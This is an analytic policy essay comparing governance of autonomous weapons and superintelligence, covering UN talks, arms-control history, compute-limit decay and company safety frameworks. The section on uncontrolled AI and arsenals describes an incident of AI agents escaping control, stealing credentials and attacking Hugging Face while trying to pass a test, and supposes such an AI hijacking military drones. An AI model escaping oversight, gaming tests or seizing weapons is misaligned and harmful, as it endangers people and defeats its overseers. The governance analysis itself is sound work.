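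The pairing therefore supplies a shared principle, that machines shouldn't take over decisions that belong to people, but doesn't require a shared treaty. Guterres also doesn't seem to rank the dangers equally. A week earlier, he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats (Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026)), but had not included killer robots.

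The UN's division of labour makes it hard for Guterres to do more than pair the two risks in speeches. In July he told the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that its subject was civilian AI, "but AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He then called for a legal ban on killer robots, though the meeting had no authority over them. The UN's scientific panel had warned in June that AI could do catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026)), but it also can't study military AI, even though an army could be the best-equipped malicious user.

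In November, Guterres asked the CCW review conference, the body that deals with autonomous weapons, for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026)). Five days later, delegates adopted a mandate that mentioned neither prohibitions nor restrictions.

Pairing the two risks can also support a case against global regulation. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, lists autonomous weapons and superintelligence together as possible new existential risks. He recommends constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies as the response to both, with no global regulator. But he also complains of "threat inflation" and wants the word "existential" reserved for dangers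 to humanity's survival. Few autonomous weapons could threaten everybody, which is a reason to stop treating the two as one problem.

China's preferred framing is broader still. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a study for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, with contributors from Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and other companies. The resulting report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), puts malicious use and "major global risks" in one chapter and proposes a single system centred on the UN. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh complain that AI governance has become fragmented while recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Most of those incidents concerned issues such as digital security, privacy and transparency, so the rise is little evidence about either catastrophic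 risk. A single system would mainly help countries that have no say in the smaller groups.

### Weapons talks as practice

Aguirre's case for linking the two risks starts from the idea that an arms race is very hard to win, because a country loses if it falls behind and also if the race leaves everyone in more danger. He argued that if the major powers avoided such a race in autonomous weapons, they would have a precedent for avoiding one in AGI, along with people and institutions experienced in doing so. In 2020 he thought weapons offered the easiest first success, because AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few companies made money from the kinds that a treaty might prohibit.

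His most persuasive point is that weapons talks at least include militaries. International bodies that work on AI, such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tend to leave out military questions so that their members can agree. But the most dangerous kind of race to AGI would be about national power, which these bodies have no practice in discussing.

Aguirre also saw technical parallels. One concerns a commander who orders an autonomous weapon to do something illegal. If the weapon can refuse, it may also disobey its owners at other times. If it can't, they have removed a safeguard that human soldiers sometimes provide. Developers of superintelligence face the same choice with much more at stake. Aguirre also suggested, less convincingly, that the conflict between making a weapon predictable and keeping enemies from exploiting it might recur among competing AGIs. One reader answered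 that if people ever had to align AGI in the middle of a fight, they would already have lost.

Other readers doubted that the practice would help much. One saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or profitable services, where treaties about warfare seem like the wrong tool. Aguirre conceded that in that case weapons rules would matter less as a precedent and bodies like the OECD would matter more, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. As of late 2026, the reader's figure looks far too low, because the leading developers are companies that sell AI services and use their models for research.

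The same reader worried that a treaty that achieved little would use up the goodwill needed for a later one on AGI. Aguirre thought that agreements usually make further agreements easier, though he allowed that political capital might run out. He also said that an AGI treaty would clearly be more important if he had to choose. Neither of them had much evidence, but it is possible to work out what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a successful weapons treaty would raise the chance of a later agreement on superintelligence by *g*, and a failed attempt would lower it by *l*. As practice, the attempt is worthwhile only if its own chance of success is greater than:

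*l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

If success would add ten percentage points and failure would subtract two, a 17% chance of success is enough for pursuing the weapons treaty to help with superintelligence on balance. If failure would subtract as much as success would add, the chance has to exceed 50%, which seems too optimistic for a treaty that includes Russia and the US after what happened in November. The weapons treaty could still be well worth pursuing for its own sake.

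A third group of objections concerned the rule itself. Critics said that requiring a "human in the loop" might only produce an official who approves everything by routine, and they wanted to see a workable proposal before the campaign began. One feared that campaigners who pushed through a bad rule on weapons would lose the trust they needed on AGI. Aguirre replied that the right comparison was with arms control, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and that without a treaty militaries set their own policy. He was right about that, but it doesn't show that any particular rule would work. Diplomats needed until 2026 just to agree on a description of the weapons. However, the Red Cross proposal to ban weapons that target people is fairly clear and doesn't depend on how carefully an official reviews each decision.

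### If an uncontrolled AI could command an arsenal

One reason to connect the two risks doesn't rely on precedent. An AI system that escapes its developer's control can steal passwords and code, as OpenAI's agents did, but to do anything physical it needs people who cooperate or machines it can control. A country with a million networked drones could provide those machines. The AI would still have to break into a military command network, which is presumably better defended than Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have to persuade soldiers to cooperate.

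This matters for drafting weapons rules because a safeguard against one danger can make the other worse. The Red Cross wants a person to be able to switch off an autonomous weapon. This usually requires a communication link, which an intruder could try to use to take control. A drone with no radio, like Russia's V2U, is very hard to hijack in flight but cannot be recalled. Designers could fit a receiver that accepts only an order to stop, though an intruder could still corrupt the software before take-off. Diplomats who thought only about civilian casualties might never consider this trade-off.

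Weapons rules would close only one route, however. A superintelligence that could design a disease wouldn't need drones.

Elias Carayannis and John Draper have proposed addressing the connection between autonomous weapons and superintelligence by ending war through a universal peace treaty. They distinguish a state using superintelligence to fight for world domination from a superintelligence waging war on its own behalf, and they think both become more likely if superintelligence arrives while states still regard war as normal. A real peace would give governments much less reason to race or to put AI in charge of weapons, so the proposal addresses a cause that the two risks share. But UN members have had a duty not to attack one another since 1945, and Russia still invaded Ukraine. If rules on AI had to wait for a peace treaty that worked, they would almost certainly come too late. The treaty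 would also bind only states, so it could restrain a superintelligence acting for itself only indirectly, by leaving it fewer weapons to seize.

### How the two problems differ

| | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Dozens of states, many suppliers and some armed groups | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, and perhaps governments later |
| What rules would regulate | Mainly use, plus a ban on some types | Mainly development, testing and internal use |
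| Scale of harm | From one death to millions, with the worst cases coming through a wider war | Up to human extinction |
| Reversibility | Armies can withdraw a weapon, but nobody can undo a nuclear war it helps to start | Possibly none after a loss of control |
| Visibility | Outsiders can see drones and wreckage, but not whether software chose the target | Outsiders can see large data centres, but not what the models inside can do |
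| Forum | The CCW, and the UN General Assembly as an alternative | No single forum: the G20, the UN's civilian dialogue, leaders' declarations and US-China talks |

The first row has the largest practical consequences. Autonomous weapons can be built from cheap parts, so many countries can acquire them, and a treaty on their use needs wide membership. A useful limit on superintelligence could begin with two governments and perhaps ten companies. Putting both subjects before the CCW would give all 128 parties a veto over rules for a technology that hardly any of them can build. Russia, for example, could hold up rules on frontier AI, in which it barely competes, to protect drones that it uses every day.

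The two risks also have very different legal starting points. Weapons diplomats can build on humanitarian law, but that law does not help decide when to stop a training run, and superintelligence has no comparable body of law. Governments also reached several of their AI agreements by excluding defence, and they might lose the civilian rules they have if they reopened that exclusion. Aguirre would answer that the exclusion leaves the worst kind of race ungoverned. He has a point, but bringing military officials into every meeting about AI seems a poor way to fix it.

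Campaigners have their own reasons to keep the subjects apart. People who have seen drones hunt soldiers in Ukraine may find that talk of superintelligence makes a weapon already in use sound like fiction. The association could also embarrass campaigners on superintelligence, since "killer robots" suggests metal soldiers, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were programs looking for a way to pass a test. Aguirre's organisation appears to run two separate campaigns. In September 2026 it helped sponsor a forum in New York that called for weapons negotiations in the CCW. That same month, Aguirre issued separate demands on frontier AI, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and addressed them to every country rather than to the CCW.

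The two risks overlap within AI companies. OODA Loop's *‘Killer Robots’ Must Be Banned, U.N. Secretary-General Says* connected Guterres's July speech to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over letting AI kill without human involvement. A licence for frontier models could forbid that use, but it couldn't replace a weapons treaty, because many drones run on simpler software.

### Which lessons carry over?

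Governments in the weapons talks accept the word "control" easily because each can decide what it means. The leaders who called for control of frontier AI in September, and Burnham with his plan for the G20, risk winning agreement that is just as empty. The definition of "superintelligence" could cause similar trouble. Moyo reported that Trump told the General Assembly people should say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage spread, a rule on superintelligence might seem to cover every chatbot.

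The lesson about timing also applies to superintelligence. When Aguirre described weapons as the easy case, he could point to the lack of companies with much to lose. Drone-making has since become a large industry. AI companies already have far more money at stake in superintelligence than drone makers had in 2020, so supporters of an agreement on superintelligence can't expect a similar period of little commercial opposition in which to negotiate.

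A weapons treaty without the major powers could still do some good, as the landmine treaty did, but a ban without the US and China would not cover most of the companies able to build superintelligence. A ban on it could also tolerate less cheating than a weapons treaty could. One reader told Aguirre that weapons rules would only delay the inevitable, since universities and delivery companies develop much the same navigation software. He replied that weapons built by amateurs, or by armies in secret, are a smaller danger than an open arms race between major powers. His reply holds for drones, because a few hundred illegal ones can't kill a million people, but not for superintelligence, where one secret project might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

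Guterres urged states in July not to "wait for atrocity to act" on autonomous weapons. If they wait, they could still write a better rule after an atrocity. Losing control of a superintelligence might leave no such chance, so rules for it have to apply during development, a stage the weapons talks have mostly not addressed.

The Trump-Xi talks are a more promising place than the CCW to address the connections between the two risks. They already cover both AI incidents and human involvement in military decisions, and only two governments have to agree. The two leaders could promise, for instance, that no AI system will be able to release weapons through a network it has broken into, and have their militaries explain to each other how they prevent this. Such an agreement would not require a treaty on all autonomous weapons or a shared view of whether superintelligence should exist.

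## Has a weapon ever been restrained before it was widely used?

Governments have restrained at least one weapon before it was widely used. In 1995, they banned lasers designed to blind people just as Chinese and American manufacturers were getting ready to supply them, and as far as anyone knows, no army has used one in war since. Armies gave up very little, though, because the ban left them almost every other use of lasers. Attempts to restrain technologies that states valued more, such as bombing from the air and atomic energy, mostly failed. Autonomous weapons look more like these technologies than like blinding lasers. Superintelligence is harder to classify, because few companies can get close to building it, which could make it easier to restrain, but governments may want it more than any weapon.

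### What the laser protocol prohibits

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the fourth protocol to the CCW, prohibits states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also prohibits states from transferring such weapons to anyone else.

The word "specifically" nearly left a loophole in the ban on blinding laser weapons. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) describes the talks from inside the ICRC's legal division. American delegates said the word covered a weapon that had blinding as just one of its functions, but the French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The ICRC pressed delegates to spell out the American meaning, and the final text covers weapons with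 blinding as their "sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

Armies can still lawfully use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they commit no violation if one of these lasers blinds somebody by accident. They can even use a laser to burn someone to death, an anomaly that a guest post on Just Security uses to argue against banning specific technologies at all.

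The protocol also allows lasers that attack optical equipment, its most awkward exception. A beam aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes, leaving the binoculars unharmed. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that blindness incidental. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that campaigners at the talks thought the exception amounted to not regulating the weapons at all.

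The protocol also does not prohibit making or storing blinding lasers. Ten states wanted it to, but four objected that a production ban would need inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them.

### Why the Pentagon gave way

Sweden first proposed a ban on laser weapons in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland in 1986, most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden then narrowed its proposal, and by 1988 it accepted that armies could use lasers to dazzle soldiers and find targets, according to a legal review that the ICRC has republished. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In 1994 it published a brochure that linked lasers to a weapon people already hated, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

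In January 1995, the US was still the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose a protocol on blinding lasers. That spring, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, advertised in a leaflet as able to "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, in a programme expected to cost $250 million. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because governments could no longer dismiss the weapons as a distant prospect.

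Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, the Pentagon reversed its position. A senior official, Jan Lodal, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The following month, the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser.

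People still disagree about how useful the weapons were. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military value, while a post on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, says their value was considerable. The army had wanted them enough to order 20. But the ban still allowed lasers that dazzle temporarily. A soldier can't aim while dazzled, so permanent blindness adds a lot of suffering and not much advantage. The US also got a definition based closely on its own new policy, and it kept the exception for optical equipment.

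The Pentagon also had a selfish reason to agree, since a well-equipped army could expect to be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. A blinding laser would have cost about as much as an ordinary rifle, so poorer armies and armed groups would soon have had them too. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* quotes a 1991 expert report's estimate that rich countries would be the only owners for 20 or 30 years at most.

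The ban on blinding lasers seems to have held. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 member states as of July 2024. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, found that no member had violated the ban and that no state had used the weapons in armed conflict. American troops took prototypes to the 1991 Gulf War but didn't use them, so Human Rights Watch goes a little too far in saying that nobody ever produced such weapons. Without inspections, nobody can rule out secret stocks, but widespread use would be hard to hide because doctors would see soldiers with burned retinas. An autonomous drone leaves no such evidence, because its victims' wounds are the same whether a pilot or software chose the target.

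### Weather weapons and war balloons

The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans the hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, for instance to cause floods or earthquakes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It followed an American campaign between 1967 and 1972 to seed clouds over Southeast Asia, which aimed to prolong the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The campaign had doubtful results and attracted very bad publicity. The US and the Soviet Union then submitted identical drafts of a treaty, which made the rest of the negotiation fairly easy.

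No country has openly broken the Environmental Modification Convention, but that is weak evidence that bans work, because states gave up something they mostly couldn't do. Nobody had shown that an army could steer a storm or set off an earthquake, and an army that wants to destroy a road can bomb it.

Restraint on bombing from balloons weakened as the technology improved. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, but only for five years, partly because they expected airships that could be steered, and therefore aimed, before long. By the time they discussed renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and no longer wanted the ban. Britain, which had refused to join in 1899, now supported it because it worried that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. In November 1911, an Italian pilot dropped the first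 bombs from an aeroplane, over Libya.

Both sides in 1907 followed their interests, so a weapon's potential doesn't always work against a ban. States that expect to lose from a new weapon may want to stop it because it is promising, but they need the likely winners to agree.

The delegates of 1899 also banned shells designed to spread poison gas. In 1915, Germany released gas from canisters instead, which the wording didn't cover.

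### Atomic energy and germ weapons

The Baruch Plan tried to restrain a weapon known to be decisive. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would have had inspectors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The US would have given up its few atomic bombs once the system was working.

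The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled afterwards. The American plan would have made the Soviet Union admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the US still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the US would have disarmed with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly trying to build bombs, as it was. The talks deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

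A plan with smaller, matched steps might have eased the dispute over who had to act first, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, because Stalin wanted a bomb and didn't want foreigners inspecting Soviet industry. Any agreement on superintelligence would face a similar dispute over who stops when. If the US stopped first, it might lose its lead, and if everyone stopped at once, China would be accepting second place.

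The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. It avoided a fight over inspection by not requiring any. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, after his advisers judged that the weapons had little use on the battlefield. Trager argues that this low opinion of the weapons also explains why the convention has no monitoring. Governments regarded chemical weapons as more effective, and the later treaty on chemical weapons does provide for inspectors.

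Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work into a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. Other members of the convention could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leading scientists, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The convention didn't provide for inspections, so the Americans had no good way to prove they weren't.

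Trager nevertheless thinks the convention has probably done some good. Hardly any government now claims to have biological weapons, and a scientist who worked on them couldn't admit it to colleagues. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect ban on a weapon whose effects can be contained after it is used.

### How do autonomous weapons and superintelligence score?

Researchers have tried to derive general conditions for restraint from this kind of history. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, divide them into whether states want a limit, which depends on how useful and how horrible a weapon seems, and whether they could make one work. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looks at six features of weapons, including how effective they are and whether armies have already deployed them. Crootof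 combined her own list of conditions with Watts's and found that only one of the twelve, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

The scores below use six conditions, with 0 for unmet, 1 for partly met and 2 for met. They are rough judgments.

| Condition | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | 2: blinding added little to dazzling | 0: they work through jamming and react faster than people | 0: possibly decisive |
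| Narrow definition | 2: designed to blind | 0: covers everything from mines to swarms | 0: no agreed test |
| Substitutes | 2: dazzlers and ordinary guns | 1: piloted drones, until someone jams them | 1: narrower AI for medicine or science |
| Stigma | 2: a link to poison gas | 1: strong for "killer robots", weak for missile defence | 1: public fear, but people like using AI |
| Few producers | 1: few, but many more expected | 0: dozens of countries | 2: a few companies and chip makers |
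| Means of checking | 1: the injuries would show | 0: the software is hidden | 1: data centres are visible, but not what models can do |
| Total out of 12 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Autonomous weapons score badly partly because the category is so broad. The Red Cross wants a ban on those that target people, which would score 2 for definition and probably 2 for stigma, bringing its total to 5. Such a ban would still have to overcome the weapons' military value, their many producers and the difficulty of checking compliance. Maas and colleagues named nine countries investing in military AI in 2023, and cheap drones have since added many more producers.

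The type of rule also matters. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans have usually held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the failed limits on submarines and bombing. An army under pressure tends to stretch any exceptions the rules allow. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is a complete ban, but its proposed limits on where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate look more like the rules that failed.

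Complicated agreements can last when only two countries need to agree and the limits apply in peacetime, as with many of the American and Soviet nuclear treaties. Limits on superintelligence could meet both conditions, so they might last too. They might not need a treaty at first. Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status made little difference to whether restraint lasted, and they cite the superpowers' tacit restraint over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.

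The totals shouldn't carry much weight, because the conditions aren't equally important. Watts and Crootof regard effectiveness as perhaps the most important, and a ban on a very valuable weapon could fail even if it met every other condition well. The military value of superintelligence, though, depends on whether governments expect to control it, and that expectation could change. A government that expects to control it sees an unmatched strategic advantage, while one that expects to lose control sees a danger to itself and has a reason to stop even if its rivals don't. Good evidence that governments would lose control could therefore raise the score for military value from 0 to 2. A similar change is unlikely for drones, because armies can already see that they work.

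Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime far more than law does. Bashar al-Assad, for example, used poison gas on Syrians who couldn't respond in kind. The same fear might restrain two armies with equal drone fleets, but not a state that expected superintelligence to make retaliation impossible.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2019 ICRC blog post, argues that states are most likely to accept a ban when a weapon is almost ready for use but has not yet been used. Blinding laser weapons were at that stage in 1995, when they were on sale but had no victims. Simple autonomous weapons have already passed that stage, and it could be very short for superintelligence.

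### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

Policymakers compare AI with nuclear weapons more than with lasers or balloons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in that comparison. Many propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium, or creating an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The comparison with uranium has important limits. Like uranium, chips are physical and come from a limited number of suppliers, but they aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find it harder to detect hidden ones. A finished model is also easier to spread than a bomb because it is a file, which a thief can copy and run without repeating the training.

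Nuclear weapons also began as a government project, the US Manhattan Project, while private companies own the leading AI models and earn money from them. By the time Baruch spoke, the world had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the Hugging Face incident killed nobody. A country can also give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, whereas giving up superintelligence would mean giving up its peaceful uses too, except those that weaker AI could provide.

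Hatz still defends the comparison. She argues that it supplies useful concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid past mistakes. In her view, even finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI counts as a lesson. That last claim is too generous, because a comparison can hardly fail if both similarities and differences support it. We can also see that software is easy to copy without studying uranium.

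Some of the warnings are more useful because they concern people rather than physics. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. Ord concludes that an AI developer can't safely leave safety research until the last moment on the assumption that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting that spread. If they are right, the time to seek a serious agreement on AI is when both the US and China feel endangered, and an American lead may delay that moment.

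### How much can a handful of cases show?

Many different theories would fit the laser protocol, the weather convention, the balloon declaration, the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention equally well. Six conditions that are each met or unmet can combine in 64 ways, and these five cases cover at most five of them. People also choose cases to suit their arguments. Human Rights Watch points to blinding lasers, while Crootof thinks autonomous weapons have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban. Weapons that governments decided not to develop are mostly missing from everyone's list because they left few records.

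The successes also tend to be the least informative cases, because weapons of low military value are easier to ban and more likely to go unused anyway. Suppose a weapon has a 95% chance of going unused for 30 years under an effective ban and a 50% chance without one. Someone who initially thought the ban was as likely to work as not should, after 30 years without use, be about 66% confident that it worked. If the weapon was so unappealing that it had a 90% chance of going unused without an effective ban, that confidence should rise only to 51%.

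Events inside the Pentagon in 1995 are better evidence than the decades of non-use. The US opposed a ban in January, but in October it cancelled a weapon it was buying, and its officials explained why at the time. This is good evidence that public pressure and the prospect of the weapon spreading can change a major power's policy within months. It doesn't show whether they would have been enough if the army had needed the weapon.

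## How can a rule be written for a technology that is still changing?

Drafters can make a rule last by fixing its purpose in the treaty or statute and leaving the measurements to an annex that officials can change quickly. For autonomous weapons, a rule about what a person must decide will probably last longest, because it doesn't depend on how the machine works. For superintelligence, no single measure is good enough. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to apply but may go out of date within a few years, while tests of what a model can do are more relevant but can miss some of its abilities. The best available design seems to be to use computing power to determine who must run tests, then base any further requirements on the results.

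### Five ways to define what is forbidden

Suppose governments want to stop both drones that hunt people without human approval and AI that can build its own successors. They could define either by its technology, its function, a quantity, a demonstrated capability or an effect. Each kind of rule has a typical way of failing.

| Basis of the rule | Drones that hunt people | AI that builds its successors |
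|---|---|---|
| Technology | Ban quadcopters with facial recognition. Makers switch to wheeled robots that detect body heat. | Ban the use of large language models in AI research. Developers switch to another kind of model. |
| Function | Require a person to approve each human target. An officer approves hundreds at a glance. | Require a person to direct all AI research. Staff approve whatever the system proposes. |
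| Quantity | Allow at most 1,000 drones per attack. Each drone gets better at killing. | Ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Better methods get more out of the same number. |
| Capability | Ban drones that can find people unaided in a test. A later software update adds the ability. | Ban models that match human researchers in a test. The test misses the ability. |
| Effect | Ban drones that cause mass civilian deaths. Nobody can prove the effect until people are dead. | Ban AI that could destroy humanity. Nobody can prove it in time. |

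Rules that name a specific technology are the easiest to write but usually the first to fail. Germany, for example, got around the ban on gas shells by releasing gas from canisters. Scher and colleagues worry that an agreement limited to machine learning would push researchers towards methods it does not cover. They therefore define AI very broadly, but admit that the definition may be too broad and might need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers.

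They define superintelligence by its effect, as any AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This describes the danger well but gives an inspector nothing to measure. They get around this with a legal presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The inspector then only has to show that the developer broke a limit.

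Numerical limits are most durable when the number measures the harm itself. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships, but engineers could fit more fighting power into each ton. Training computation is more like tonnage, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of it.

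Very general wording, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment," avoids all these problems, but it is hard to think of a weapon that clearly violates it. That vagueness is largely why the wording will never go out of date.

### How quickly does a compute limit go out of date?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *k* each year, then after *n* years a fixed limit permits models as capable as those that first needed:

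limit × *k*ⁿ

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. With their figure of *k* = 3, after three years people could legally train a model that would originally have taken 27 times as much computation, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is above the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk.

The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is a little lower. Tadepalli averaged four measurements of efficiency and got a yearly growth rate of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, which makes *k* about 2.5 and the three-year figure about 16. He wanted to know how fast automated researchers could multiply, so he gave half of the weight to the efficiency of running models rather than training them. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide for a training limit.

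Other estimates are far higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put *k* at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability.

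Nobody knows how many calculations the first dangerous model would take, so the last column below assumes 10²⁷ with the methods in use when the limit starts.

| Estimate | *k* | Growth in what the limit permits after three years | Years until the limit permits the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 16 times | 7.5 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 27 times | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 216 times | 3.9 |
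| Epoch AI | 10 | 1,000 times | 3 |
| MIRI | 60 | 216,000 times | 1.7 |

Models also gain abilities after their main training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* looked at early models that developers had trained further to reason step by step. On some maths and science tests, this further training improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training would have, and it probably took less than 20% more computation. Multiplying Tadepalli's 16 by 10 gives 160, so after three years the limit could permit abilities that once took 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations to reach, more than the threshold in California's SB 53. This estimate may count some progress twice, because his running-cost figures could already reflect better reasoning. Epoch AI's *k* of 10 already includes training of this kind, so it shouldn't be multiplied again.

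Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this with a separate limit of 10²³ calculations on further training of existing models. But further training accounted for only about half of the gain. The rest came from running the model for longer each time someone used it, which no training limit covers. Using models is also getting cheaper. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

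A limit may well last longer than these figures suggest, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ calculations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such improvements could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, much of the measured gain came from building bigger models, which a limit would stop. Tadepalli estimates that the gain that doesn't depend on size was only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. At that rate, the limit would permit only 1.3 times as much after three years. Epoch AI warns, however, that this evidence is extrapolated from small experiments over five orders of magnitude and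 leaves out gains from better data.

Governments could keep lowering the limit to match. Dividing it by 3 each year would bring it from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years, a level that 16 H100 chips could easily reach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that each reduction means monitoring smaller groups of chips, and that the approach would probably fail if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model. A compute limit therefore works only for a time, and the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues would attach to it are meant to extend that time.

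A threshold that only requires companies to report has the opposite problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. After three years at that rate, a reporting threshold set at the frontier would also cover models trained with 1/125 as much computation as the largest. Most of those models might be harmless by then, while a dangerous model trained with less computation could still fall below the threshold.

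### If-then commitments

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they limit the computation used to train it because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Once a model exists, its abilities can be tested. A developer can therefore make an "if-then" commitment, agreeing in advance to take a specific step, such as improving security or delaying release, if a test shows a certain ability. The developer has to agree beforehand because people who have just built a valuable model have a strong incentive to decide that a worrying result isn't so bad.

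The leading AI companies have put commitments like this into voluntary safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, aimed mainly at biological and other mass-casualty weapons. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with its ChatGPT agent that July. In April, however, OpenAI had revised its framework to let it relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is commercially understandable, but it lets the least careful company loosen the rules for others.

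Companies can also redraw the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect within ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) records updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A company that discovers a badly drawn threshold ought to fix it, but it can change a voluntary policy without outside approval, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or merely suits the company. Anthropic does publish marked-up comparisons of the versions, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed.

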